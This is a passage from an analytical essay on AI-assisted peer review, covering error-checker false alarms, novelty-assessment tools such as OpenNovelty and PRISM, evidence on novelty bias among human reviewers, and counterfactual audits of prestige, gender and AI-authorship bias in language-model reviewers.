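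An editor could use even the 30% checker to choose which papers to examine more closely, since a flagged paper is six times as likely to be flawed as the average submission. The checker would be a bad basis for automatic rejection, because seven in ten of the rejected papers would be sound.

Published tests rarely measure the share of sound papers that a checker flags. That share depends on what counts as a flaw. The checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged something in almost every paper, so an editor who counted every mistake would have to send nearly all the papers for further checks.

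Zubeldia and colleagues used copies of papers without planted errors to measure the share of individual flags that were false. The share was below 10% for most systems, but much higher for mathematical flags. Among the leading systems, 30% of mathematical flags were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers. By comparison, if 54% of the 316 flags in *To Err Is Human* were mathematical, as were 54% of all the checker's flags, at most about 31% of those mathematical flags can have been false.

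The second model in *To Err Is Human*, which filtered out false alarms, may account for some of the difference. How the flags were checked may also matter. People checked them in *To Err Is Human*, whereas Zubeldia and colleagues used the mathematics module of Skepthical, a reviewer they had built and were also testing. This could favour Skepthical if the module tends to make the same mistakes as the full reviewer.

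### Fabricated criticisms and tools that reduce them

False alarms have several causes. In one of the papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked, the software that converted the PDF into text dropped a square root, so a correct formula looked wrong. In another, the checker objected to an unusual use of the letter Z, although the authors had defined it. Models can also flag something real as invented because it is newer than the models' training data. Some models misread a valid proof and confidently describe a gap that isn't there.

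Better PDF software and web search can deal with some of these problems. Jayaram and colleagues say they have addressed parsing failures and outdated knowledge, but are still working on faulty reasoning. NeurIPS reports that the 2026 version of the tool has better search and fact-checking to reduce fabrication, but still warns authors that the tool may flag correct statements and miss real flaws.

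Authors' opinions suggest that AI feedback still needs much improvement. In the conference surveys, 65% of ICML respondents and 56% of STOC respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Users of the system in *Beyond Imitation* agreed with 92% of the strengths they rated but only 68% of the weaknesses. Authors have a reason to reject criticism, so some of the weaknesses they disputed were probably real.

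A system may not use the tools it is given. In the astrophysics test, Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, access to arXiv, but it never retrieved a cited paper. Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers, caught 47% of the planted citation errors, compared with 27% for Claude Code. Compulsory reading brought no clear advantage on machine-learning papers, probably because the models already knew that literature better. Running code helped with calculations. Claude Code found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers, compared with 79% for the same model without tools. It makes sense to require systems to run code wherever a program can settle the question, and to show the editor the calculation or quotation behind each criticism.

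### A fatal flaw on a long list

The one criticism that matters in a review doesn't help if nobody notices it. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real problems, but an editor would have had to read about 51 comments per paper to find out. Pooling reviews from several systems makes this worse. The 11 systems in Litvak's results made a combined 364 comments per paper, including duplicates.

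Jayaram and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model lists ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical error each time. Ten runs produce 100 issues, and the critical error appears among them once on average. If the runs are independent, there is about a 35% chance that it doesn't appear at all.

Planted-error tests can reward evaluators for listing many criticisms, because finding the planted error counts wherever it appears in the review. One remedy is to check whether the error also changes the score the evaluator gives the paper. *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) compared AI reviewers' scores before and after planting flaws, and found that scores fell most for overclaiming, where conclusions go beyond the results. A useful test would require the evaluator to report the error, explain which claim it affects and lower the mark for rigour accordingly.

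Sorting errors by seriousness is also difficult. Of the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed, the checker classed 76 as potentially substantive and human annotators classed 86 that way, with 62 in common. The checker therefore classed as minor 24 mistakes that the annotators considered substantive, including a false statement about matrix multiplication that was used in a corollary. The annotators sometimes disagreed with each other as well.

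An organiser could ask the AI reviewer to start with any criticism that would invalidate a main claim, and to name that claim. Minor corrections could go in a separate list for the authors. Separating the two would make it easier to apply a minimum standard of rigour.

### Where an expert is still needed

Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and the adequacy of experiments from their benchmark because such questions often lack a clear correct answer. But a missing control can matter more than a wrong equation. To recognise one, a reviewer has to know what else could have produced the result, which may depend on how a particular instrument behaves or how patients usually drop out of a trial. Litvak's test included omissions that every system missed, which suggests that AI evaluators need help here.

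Code and data need separate attention. The tests by Zubeldia, Teo, Litvak, Bianchi and their colleagues used papers without their code or raw data, so they provide no evidence that a checker would find a bug that produced a plausible table.

Experts also have to decide what follows from a correct warning. The checker in *To Err Is Human* found an invalid step in a proof from a paper on neural networks for graphs. That left open whether the authors could repair the proof. A human reviewer then showed that the theorem itself was false by constructing two different graphs to which the method could give the same representation.

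## Novelty and significance

A paper can be free of errors and still add nothing to its field. Reviewers usually call this a lack of novelty, but the term conflates three questions: whether the work has been done before, whether it departs from current thinking, and whether it matters.

Whether anyone has done the work before is a question of fact about the literature, even if nobody finds the answer. Whether it departs from current thinking depends on what researchers in the field believe and how they usually work. A study that applies a standard method to a new dataset may have no precedent and still surprise nobody. The work's importance depends partly on how others later use it, which reviewers cannot look up.

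In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) recall that *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, for being "too removed from reality". The objection was that the paper departed too far from accepted physics, and a search for earlier papers couldn't have settled it.

A single novelty score doesn't show whether the reviewer was judging if the work is new or if it is important. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) describes overloaded reviewers who write "not novel enough" without a clear reason. If the reviewer thinks the work repeats an earlier paper, the authors can explain the difference, but that reply doesn't help if the reviewer meant that the result is unimportant.

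### Searching for precedents

OpenNovelty, a system from Fudan University and the company WisPaper.AI, checks whether anyone has already done the work a paper reports. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) walks through the process for one paper, which introduced AgentGym-RL, a framework for training language-model agents on tasks with many steps.

A language model first reduces the paper to a short phrase for its core task and one to three claimed contributions. For each, it writes a search query and two paraphrases of it, because another group may have described the same idea in different words. For the AgentGym-RL paper, this produced 12 queries.

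An academic search engine then returned 2,328 results. The system kept only those marked as highly relevant, removed duplicates, and took the top 50 for the core task and the top 10 for each contribution. This left 73 papers. The ranking ignores citation counts because a paper published last month can already contain a submission's ideas but have no citations yet.

Next, the model sorts the core-task papers into a tree of topics, which shows which papers are closest to the submission. It then compares the full text of the submission with one earlier paper at a time, and decides whether that paper can refute each claimed contribution's novelty, cannot refute it, or leaves it unclear. For a verdict of "can refute", the model must quote a passage from both papers. A separate program checks that the quotations exist, and changes the verdict to "cannot refute" if it can't verify them. In the AgentGym-RL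 example, one earlier paper covered training agents in a single environment, and the verdict was "cannot refute" because the new framework also covered web navigation, games and tasks for simulated robots. A fixed template turns the results into a report.

"Cannot refute" is a weak verdict, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The search engine may not index the relevant paper, especially if it is very recent or not in English. The system can also filter the paper out. For AgentGym-RL, 163 different papers passed the relevance check for the core task, and the system dropped 113 of them to stay within its limit of 50.

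The system's definition of a contribution excludes pure experimental results, so if a paper's only new element is a surprising measurement, the system doesn't check it. The system also compares a submission with earlier papers one at a time, so a submission that only combines the ideas of two earlier papers may pass, because neither contains the whole claim. Software often garbles equations when extracting them from a PDF, and the system does not analyse figures or tables. The quotation check confirms that the quoted words appear in the source, but the model could still be wrong that two passages describe the same idea.

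Authors could exploit these gaps by using vague terms or leaving out links to earlier work. Zhang and colleagues accept that the system will miss some precedents in order to avoid false accusations, which is sensible when a report might lead to a paper's rejection. An area chair should therefore treat the report as a list of papers to read, and a report that lists none as only weak evidence of novelty.

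Nobody yet knows how often the system's verdicts are right. Zhang and colleagues ran it on more than 500 highly rated ICLR 2026 submissions and report that it appears to find related papers that authors overlooked. They plan to compare its verdicts with those of experts. The 182 papers with human novelty assessments in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* could provide a first test of the verdicts.

### PRISM and the grounding of novelty judgements

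A related question is whether the literature supports what reviewers write about novelty. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) includes novelty assessment as one of four dimensions in a benchmark, and compares comments on novelty with earlier papers. Depth of analysis measures how much of a review is evidence, and whether that evidence refers to the paper or to other research. A third dimension covers the share of known flaws that a reviewer finds and whether the serious ones come first. Constructiveness measures whether comments are specific, justified, polite and useful to authors.

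The researchers tested five AI reviewers on 600 papers, 200 each from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025, and scored human reviews the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the AI judge.

| Reviewer | Depth | Novelty | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found | Serious flaws first | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.493 | 0.802 | 0.311 | 0.253 | 0.975 | 0.556 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.483 | 0.789 | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.969 | 0.530 |
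| DeepReview | 0.481 | 0.769 | 0.349 | 0.231 | 0.967 | 0.636 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.363 | 0.800 | 0.644 | 0.470 | 0.972 | 0.586 |
| SEA | 0.397 | 0.854 | 0.197 | 0.208 | 0.984 | 0.491 |
| TreeReview | 0.339 | 0.813 | 0.245 | 0.316 | 0.977 | 0.495 |

For the novelty score, the judge compares each comment with earlier papers and gives it between −2 (contradicted) and +2 (fully supported). The benchmark gives more weight to the more relevant papers, averages over the comments, and rescales the result:

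novelty score = (average support + 2) / 4

A score of 0.5 means that, on average, the literature neither supports nor contradicts the reviewer. SEA's score of 0.854 corresponds to an average support of 1.42, and the human score of 0.802 to 1.21.

SEA probably leads partly because it called the work novel in 83% of its novelty comments, compared with 62% for human reviewers. Such praise is easier to support than criticism, because the judge can accept "this is novel" when the search finds nothing similar but needs a specific earlier paper to accept "this is not novel". DeepReview called the work novel least often, in 41% of its comments, and had the lowest score. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues warn that the measure does not establish whether a paper is novel.

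The judge is also crude. It is given only the titles and abstracts of earlier papers, whereas OpenNovelty compares full texts. When senior researchers rescored the same novelty comments, their scores were within one point of the judge's 75.7% of the time. Two scores picked at random on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time.

No system led on every dimension. Reviewer2 found twice as many critical flaws as the human reviewers but backed fewer of its statements with evidence. TreeReview devoted about a quarter of its effort to formatting and presentation. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues conclude that none of the systems matched the balance of human reviewers. That conclusion is less clear for DeepReview, which beat the human reviewers on critical flaws and constructiveness and came within 0.04 of them on every other dimension.

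They also compared accepted papers with rejected ones. Human reviews had higher novelty scores on accepted papers and found a larger share of the flaws in rejected ones. The AI reviewers' results barely differed between the two groups, which Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues take as their strongest evidence that AI reviewers lack human judgement. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because both metrics measure the quality of the review, not the paper. A reviewer who found every flaw would score 100% on both good and bad papers. The human reviews had also helped determine which papers the conferences accepted.

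### How people receive new ideas

Even if AI reviewers undervalue new ideas, human reviewers may be no better. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, who didn't know the applicants' names. Researchers whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower, on a ten-point scale, than those whose work was furthest from it.

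Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting the pairs of a proposal's subject keywords, assigned by a librarian, that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose slightly with a little novelty, then fell sharply for the most novel fifth of proposals. The random assignment doesn't help here, because novelty can't be assigned at random. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the applicants' records and the topic, but could not rule out that very novel proposals really were less likely to succeed. The estimate also comes from only 689 of the 2,130 evaluations, which would be about 50 proposals.

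Published papers give some reason to think that reviewers are too cautious. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined research articles from 2001 in every discipline, and called a paper novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. A summary of the working version (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) reports that the most novel 1% of papers had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the most-cited papers in their field over 14 years, but appeared in journals whose impact factor (the average number of recent citations per article) was 18% lower than for comparable papers. The novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited in the first three years, and their extra citations came mainly from other fields. Information Matters (2022) describes a study of 700,000 publications in which more novel papers took longer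 to get through journals.

Wang and colleagues could study only papers that some journal had accepted. Teplitskiy and colleagues also had records of rejections from 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, and they found the opposite preference. Journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. This preference came mainly from editors. Among papers that reviewers had liked equally well, editors at *Cell* accepted the most novel 18.1 points more often than the least novel.

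These records are incomplete. The researchers mostly calculated novelty from published versions, so they left out rejected manuscripts they couldn't find in print, including about half of *Cell*'s rejections. If the most unusual manuscripts are the least likely to be published elsewhere, the preference for novelty is smaller than it looks. The preference was similar in a smaller set of manuscripts as originally submitted to *Cell*, which is somewhat reassuring.

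The studies may disagree partly because they consider different degrees of novelty. A manuscript in the top fifth is much less unusual than one in the top 1%. Journals may welcome moderate novelty and resist extreme novelty, as the medical researchers did. Teplitskiy and colleagues also found that papers generally did best when they combined a few unusual references with a mostly conventional list, although *Cell*'s editors preferred less conventional papers.

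Grant reviewers also judge work at an earlier stage than journal reviewers do. Teplitskiy and colleagues draw on a model from Gross and Bergstrom's *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021), in which unbiased reviewers can reject a novel proposal but accept the resulting paper. Suppose reviewers give an unusual idea a 10% chance of being true and a conventional one 80%, and that a study confirms 80% of true ideas and 5% of false ones. The unusual proposal then has only a 12.5% chance of a positive result, against 65% for the conventional one. But if both studies succeed, belief in the unusual idea rises from 10% to 64%, while belief in the conventional one rises from 80% to 98%, so reviewers learn much more from the unusual paper. An AI evaluator that marks down novel proposals may therefore be estimating the risk fairly, but marking down finished work for its novelty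 would be harder to defend.

### Can a model trained on past text value a break with it?

The main argument against AI judges of novelty is that their training may lead them to undervalue original work. A language model learns to predict existing text, so it learns which questions, methods and conclusions usually go together. It therefore assigns low probability to work that breaks with these patterns. If it also treats improbable work as wrong or unimportant, it will give the most original papers low scores. Porsdam Mann and colleagues mention the risk that models will reproduce biases in their training data and suppress innovative approaches. Further training on old reviews or citations could make the problem worse.

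The step from "improbable" to "bad" is doubtful. A model may assign a low probability to a conclusion and still find, after working through the evidence, that it is supported. Its training text also includes histories of ideas that experts wrongly dismissed. Human reviewers learn from past work too, so the argument alone can't show that models are worse reviewers than people.

One reply is that models have already produced new results, so training on past text can't confine them to repeating it. An example is the Banach-space counterexample from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, if the tool didn't find it online. This reply answers the claim that models can only recombine what they have read, but it is weaker evidence that they can recognise important work. A counterexample can be checked line by line, whereas a model has no comparable way to check that a new question is worth ten years of a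 field's attention.

Another reply is that broad training may reveal value that specialists miss. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were cited more in other fields than in their own, and a language model is trained on text from all of those fields. It might identify a technique from statistics that solves an old problem in ecology. But breadth could also lead a reviewer to give higher scores without improving its judgment. In the grant experiment, researchers outside the field gave higher scores, yet Boudreau and colleagues judged the specialists' ranking more meaningful, particularly among the best proposals.

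The most direct evidence on significance comes from *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026), which had GPT-4o referee papers from two 2024 finance meetings and then followed the papers for two years. A paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in one of the top three finance journals, after allowing for the authors' reputations. All of the score's predictive power came from the model's judgements of correctness and exposition, and none from its judgements of originality and significance. Instructions that stressed importance did not help. The same pattern held for accounting papers and for GPT-5.

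Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is right but not whether it matters. The meetings' organisers had presumably picked papers they found interesting, which would leave less variation in significance for any score to detect. Top journals can also be wrong about what matters. Still, the contrast with correctness is striking because the same test was used for both.

The success of Gong and colleagues' fine-tuned models suggests that a short description of an idea contains information about how journals will receive it. General models may not use this information well without training. But a model trained this way learns what journals have liked before, so its success is weak evidence that it can judge ideas that depart from those preferences.

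There is little evidence about how AI reviewers treat those ideas. Akella and colleagues found weak correlations between AI scores and disruption, but these only hint that models undervalue such ideas. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers kept giving low scores to some human-written papers through several rounds of simulated revision. However, ICLR's reviewers had given these papers about 5 out of 10, and the conference accepted one of them, so there is little reason to call them neglected breakthroughs.

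### A test with rejected papers

Papers that a venue rejected and the field later embraced would make a better test. Rasool and colleagues come closest to this with ReviewGuard, the model they trained on citations. They list papers that it "rescued", including CogVLM, a model that handles images and text. ICLR 2024 rejected the CogVLM paper with an average rating of 5.75, while ReviewGuard gave it 6.60. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS and collected 697 citations. The rating of another paper, on a search method for language-model agents, rose from 4.75 to 5.70.

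These increases of just under a point are no larger than ReviewGuard's usual overscoring of the papers in its test. The underlying model, Qwen2, also came out after CogVLM was public, so its training data may include information about CogVLM's reception.

Researchers could deal with the generosity by having the evaluator compare pairs of papers. Each pair would contain two papers on the same topic that the same venue rejected in the same year, only one of which later won recognition. The evaluator would have to say which paper matters more. It would read the rejected versions, because authors often improve a paper before it appears elsewhere. Guessing would be right half the time. With 400 pairs the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a score of 60% would be clearly better than chance.

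Experts who haven't seen the evaluator's answers could judge whether later work built on the paper's central idea, so that citations aren't the only measure of recognition. Suitable records exist outside machine learning. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) tracked manuscripts that three elite medical journals had accepted or rejected, and found that the editors and reviewers generally made good decisions.

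It is harder to ensure that the model has no information about how a paper was later received. Removing the authors' names won't do this, because a famous idea identifies its paper. Lu and colleagues used a model whose training data ended before the 2024 meetings, and checked that it did not recall the outcomes. That works when the outcomes are known within two years, but in the study by Wang and colleagues, highly novel papers took about four years to pull ahead in citations, and moderately novel ones took at least nine. A model with no information about these outcomes would have to be old or specially trained on old text, and it might be too weak to represent current systems.

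The cleanest solution is to start now. ICLR publishes its rejected papers, so researchers could have current models judge them, seal the answers, and check them in 2030 and again in 2035. In the meantime, they could run the test on older papers, ask the model to name the authors or describe what happened next, and discard any pair it recognises. A model may be influenced by things it can't recite, so they should also compare its accuracy on papers that won recognition before and after its training data ended. Much higher accuracy on the earlier group would suggest that the model is relying partly on memory.

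Researchers could test the argument about past text by sorting the pairs by how unusual the recognised paper was at submission. If the argument is right, the model's accuracy should fall as the papers become more unusual, and fall more than the accuracy of the original reviewers, whose scores ICLR publishes. If the model did equally badly on conventional and unusual papers, it would have trouble judging significance in general, and its training on past text would be a less likely explanation.

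## Fairness to authors

A reviewer may give an unusual idea more credit if it comes from a famous laboratory than from an unknown author. Most people would call that unfair. Fairness can also mean that a reviewer makes equally few mistakes about different groups of authors, or that authors can answer a criticism before it counts against them.

### Three meanings of fairness

*Equal treatment* means that identical papers get identical verdicts, whoever wrote them. This is Merton's norm of universalism, which *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* describes as a basis for the demand to hide authors' names. *Equal error rates* means that, for each group of authors, the evaluator rejects the same share of sound papers and accepts the same share of flawed ones. *Fair procedure* means that authors receive reasons, can reply to them and can appeal to someone who can change the decision.

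The first two can conflict. Suppose an AI reviewer never sees who wrote a paper, and it wrongly rejects 10% of sound papers that are clearly written and 50% of those that are hard to read. Group B contains more people writing in a second language.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers | 100 | 100 |
| Sound papers that are hard to read | 10 | 40 |
| Sound papers wrongly rejected | 14 | 26 |

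The reviewer applies the same standard to both groups, yet it makes nearly twice as many mistakes about group B. To bring group B's figure down to 14, the organisers would have to let it reject only 20% of that group's hard-to-read papers while still rejecting 50% of group A's. Equally hard-to-read papers would then face different standards depending on who wrote them. Training the reviewer to recognise sound work in hard-to-read papers would remove this conflict, and would be better than using separate standards if it can be done.

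Equal error rates are also hard to check, because someone has to know which papers are sound. A tester could instead plant the same kinds of error in papers from both groups and compare how many the evaluator finds and how often it raises false alarms.

Neither standard guarantees equal career outcomes. *The present and future of peer review* points out that groups can fare differently even if no single decision is biased, because people start from different positions elsewhere in the system. A rejection harms a researcher more if their contract ends in six months.

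Peer review is fair only if reviewers give their real reasons, because authors can respond only to what is in the reviews. If a model lowers a score because of an author's university but writes only about the experiments, the authors can't challenge the real cause. The same model would probably repeat the mistake on appeal, so a person should hear the appeal.

### How people respond to names and language

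*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes a 2017 experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, that tested how authors' names affect reviewers. The organisers split the reviewers at random into two groups. One group saw names and affiliations (single-blind review) and the other did not (double-blind review). Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

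Tomkins and colleagues estimated each paper's quality from its double-blind reviews. They then calculated how much prestige changed the odds that a single-blind reviewer would score a paper positively, for papers of the same estimated quality. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last column below applies each result to a paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a positive score.

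| The paper has an author who | Odds multiplied by | Chance rises from 30% to |
|---|---|---|
| is famous (at least 100 publications, and three earlier WSDM papers) | 1.63 | 41% |
| works at one of the top 50 universities for computer science | 1.58 | 40% |
| works at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 47% |

The multiplier for papers with a female author was 0.78, which could be due to chance in a study of this size. When Tomkins and colleagues combined this result with those of earlier experiments, the overall disadvantage for women was statistically significant.

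The prestige results may overstate the bias. The quality estimate rests on only two reviewers per paper, whose scores had a correlation of 0.38. If leading universities submit better papers, the university's name will predict some of the quality those two reviewers missed, which will look like favouritism. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that under plausible conditions the WSDM test raises too many false alarms. Reviewers also had some say in which papers they got, and those who could see authors' names volunteered for 22% fewer papers and preferred those from top institutions.

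*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Huber and colleagues, who approached 3,300 potential reviewers about a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known young researcher. Among those who reviewed it, 22.6% recommended rejection when they saw only the laureate's name, 48.2% when they saw no name, and 65.4% when they saw only the young researcher's name. Everyone was shown the same manuscript, so a difference in quality can't explain the gap, but we can't tell from one paper how large the effect usually is.

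The effect of country seems smaller. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* reports an experiment in which people rated research abstracts attributed to high-income or low-income countries, on scales from 0 to 100. A high-income source raised the rating for relevance by 4.5 points and the rating for strength of evidence by 1.35 points, though the second increase could be due to chance.

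There is less evidence on language. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, in which identical scientific content got lower quality ratings when the English read as non-native.

### How a counterfactual audit works

A *counterfactual audit* changes one feature of a submission, such as the author's institution, and measures the change in score. An auditor who wanted to know whether an AI reviewer favours famous universities would proceed as follows:

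1. Collect a set of papers and remove everything that identifies the real authors.
2. Make two copies of each paper that differ only in the affiliation. The same invented author might be at MIT in one copy and at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia in the other.
3. Submit each copy in a separate session, so that the model has no access to the other copy. Repeat this several times and average the scores to reduce random variation.
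4. For each paper, subtract one average from the other, and then average these differences over all the papers.

In symbols, with N papers and s for the average score of a copy:

effect = (1/N) × Σ_i [ s(paper i, identity A) − s(paper i, identity B) ]

If three papers score 6, 5 and 7 with MIT listed as the affiliation and 6, 4 and 7 with Gondar, the effect is (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.33 points. The text is the same in both copies, so only the affiliation or chance can have caused the difference. Adding a third copy with no author shows whether the model raises scores for one university or lowers them for the other.

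Whole-number scores can hide small effects. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, therefore also calculate a "soft" rating from the probability that the model gives to each possible score r:

soft rating = Σ r × P(r)

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of giving the MIT copy a 6 and a 60% chance of giving the Gondar copy a 6, and otherwise gives a 5. It would most likely print a 6 for both, but the soft ratings would be 5.7 and 5.6.

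### What the audits found

Pataranutaporn and colleagues made 27 versions of each of 330 economics papers, 8,910 in all. Twenty versions of each paper named a prominent economist or an invented person as the author, six named a university, and one was anonymous. Four models rated them on a six-point scale. GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher when they carried the name of a top male economist than when they were anonymous. That is more than the gap between its ratings of papers from the 25 highest-ranked journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Gemma and LLaMA also favoured prominent names, while Claude did not. All four models favoured MIT and Harvard.

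GPT-4o mini, Gemma and LLaMA rated papers lower under the names of top female economists than under those of top male ones. This may reflect fame rather than gender, since these are real economists and the men and women may not be equally well known. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found no such penalty for invented female names, which supports this explanation.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. They compared eight highly ranked universities with eight lower-ranked ones. The table gives some of their results for the accepted papers.

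| Model and type of rating | Higher-ranked university scored higher | Lower-ranked university scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, whole number | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, whole number | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Ministral 8B, whole number | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Ministral 8B, soft | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues take the contrast in the last two rows as a sign that safety training hides a bias without removing it. A simpler explanation is that finer scales have fewer ties. The percentages measure how often one university won, so a win by 0.01 points counts as much as a win by a whole point. A tiny preference would still matter to a conference that ranked papers by soft ratings, but these figures don't show that the hidden bias is large.

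One model, QwQ-32B, accepted 21.4% of previously rejected papers when they came from a higher-ranked university and 17.5% when they came from a lower-ranked one. It rejected 3.2% of previously accepted papers with the higher-ranked affiliation and 7.9% with the lower-ranked one. The affiliation therefore changed the outcome for about 4 or 5 papers in every 100.

Several models, including GPT-4o mini, also often gave a paper a higher score when its author was a senior researcher rather than an undergraduate, and they rarely did the opposite. An author with 100 publications at leading venues had a similar advantage over one with none. Gender effects were smaller, sometimes favoring men and sometimes women. Some models mentioned such cues explicitly in their reviews, and one review treated an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon University as a good sign.

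*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini about papers from *PNAS*, a leading journal. Acting as a reviewer, the model recommended rejecting 6.7% of papers overall. When the author was from a less prestigious university, the rejection rate was half a percentage point higher and the quality score was 0.6% lower. The extra rejections fell mainly on women, whose rejection rate relative to men's was 1.6 percentage points higher at less prestigious universities than at Harvard or Stanford.

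The number of responses makes this study look more precise than it is. All of them concern the same ten papers, so they are much better evidence of how the model treats those ten than of how it would treat others. The papers had also already passed peer review, so few were near the threshold where a small change in score could alter the verdict.

We don't know whether a current AI reviewer would be more or less biased than the people it might replace. None of the three audits had people and models judge the same manuscripts, and they used small or older models. Their effects look modest beside the human ones, but the papers and decisions were too different for a fair comparison. The half-point rise in rejections multiplies the odds of rejection by only about 1.08, whereas affiliation with a leading university multiplied the odds of a positive score at WSDM by 1.58.

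### Whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers

An AI reviewer could also favour papers that another AI system wrote. *LLM-REVal* tested this by pairing 100 human papers from ICLR with papers that a program wrote on the same topics. A reviewer built on DeepSeek-R1 scored the program's paper higher in 66% of the pairs and the human paper higher in 26%. It would have accepted 78% of the program's papers and 49% of the human ones.

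The researchers then showed human annotators the 15 pairs with the largest gaps. The annotators preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3%. The sample is small, and choosing the pairs with the largest gaps makes disagreement with the AI reviewer more likely.

Writing style may not fully explain the preference. To save time, the program predicted its experimental results instead of running experiments, and invented results can be tidier than real ones. In a separate test that came closer to isolating style, a model rephrased 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, and their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. An author who writes plainly or declines to use such a tool could therefore score lower than another with the same results.

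The AI reviewer may also have penalised papers for reporting bad news. Human-written papers scored lower if their abstracts contained more words about bias, risk and limitations. Machine-written papers with more such words scored higher, perhaps because they presented these subjects in a more positive tone. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to test whether authors lose points for being candid.

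Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for favouritism at real conferences, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a model, and called it AI-assisted if the share was above 15%. For ICLR 2024 and 2025, the average ratings were:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
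|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to every kind of paper, but the increase seemed to be 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. This gap hardly changed when Sharma and colleagues controlled for research area.

However, the averages compare different papers. Sharma and colleagues then compared the two ratings for each of the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The extra leniency shrank to 0.096 points, which could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.058).

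To explain the rest, Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as a guide to its quality. AI-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, and the best papers about the same. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more from this leniency. The researchers conclude that the apparent favouritism was mostly leniency towards weak papers in general.

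A reviewer with no preference can also appear to favor AI-assisted papers. If it gave every paper 6.5, its scores would be higher than the human reviewers' scores in the table by 2.35 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.38 points for human ones, a gap of almost one point. The reviews that Sharma and colleagues generated entirely with GPT-4o were close to this, with nearly all ratings between 6 and 7.

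Some doubt remains about average papers, for which one analysis still found extra leniency of about half a point. The within-paper comparison did not confirm this, but it included only 131 AI-assisted papers of average quality, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The two studies are compatible. Leniency can't explain the result in *LLM-REVal*, because a reviewer that gave every paper nearly the same score would produce ties, and this reviewer scored the machine-written papers higher. At the real conferences, AI-assisted papers received lower ratings than human papers, even in AI-assisted reviews. *LLM-REVal* used papers written entirely by a program and reviews with no person involved, and the preference it found may weaken when people do the research and decide the scores.

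General leniency can still result in unequal treatment of authors, since a weak paper gains almost half a point if its reviewer happens to use a model. ICML 2026 asked authors and reviewers how much language model use they accept, and matched them accordingly. Under such a policy, authors could gain by choosing the permissive option for weak papers.

### Whether AI bias is easier to measure and correct

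AI bias is easier to measure than human bias. People remember what they have read, and they may behave differently if they know they are being tested for prejudice. Participants in the experiment on countries were told that it was a speed-reading survey. A model needs no cover story, and it doesn't remember the previous copy of a paper unless someone supplies it. Organisers could audit a model on hundreds of papers before a conference opens, but they would have to repeat the audit whenever they changed the model or the prompt.

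Correcting the bias is harder. Howell and colleagues cite evidence that telling a model to ignore prestige brings only superficial or unstable improvements. Subtracting the average effect from famous authors' scores would penalise those whose names had made no difference. Further training may help. Howell and colleagues suggest that gender effects are often small because developers have worked to reduce social bias, and note that nobody seems to have made a similar effort for institutional prestige. Training can also overcorrect, and some models in the audits favoured women.

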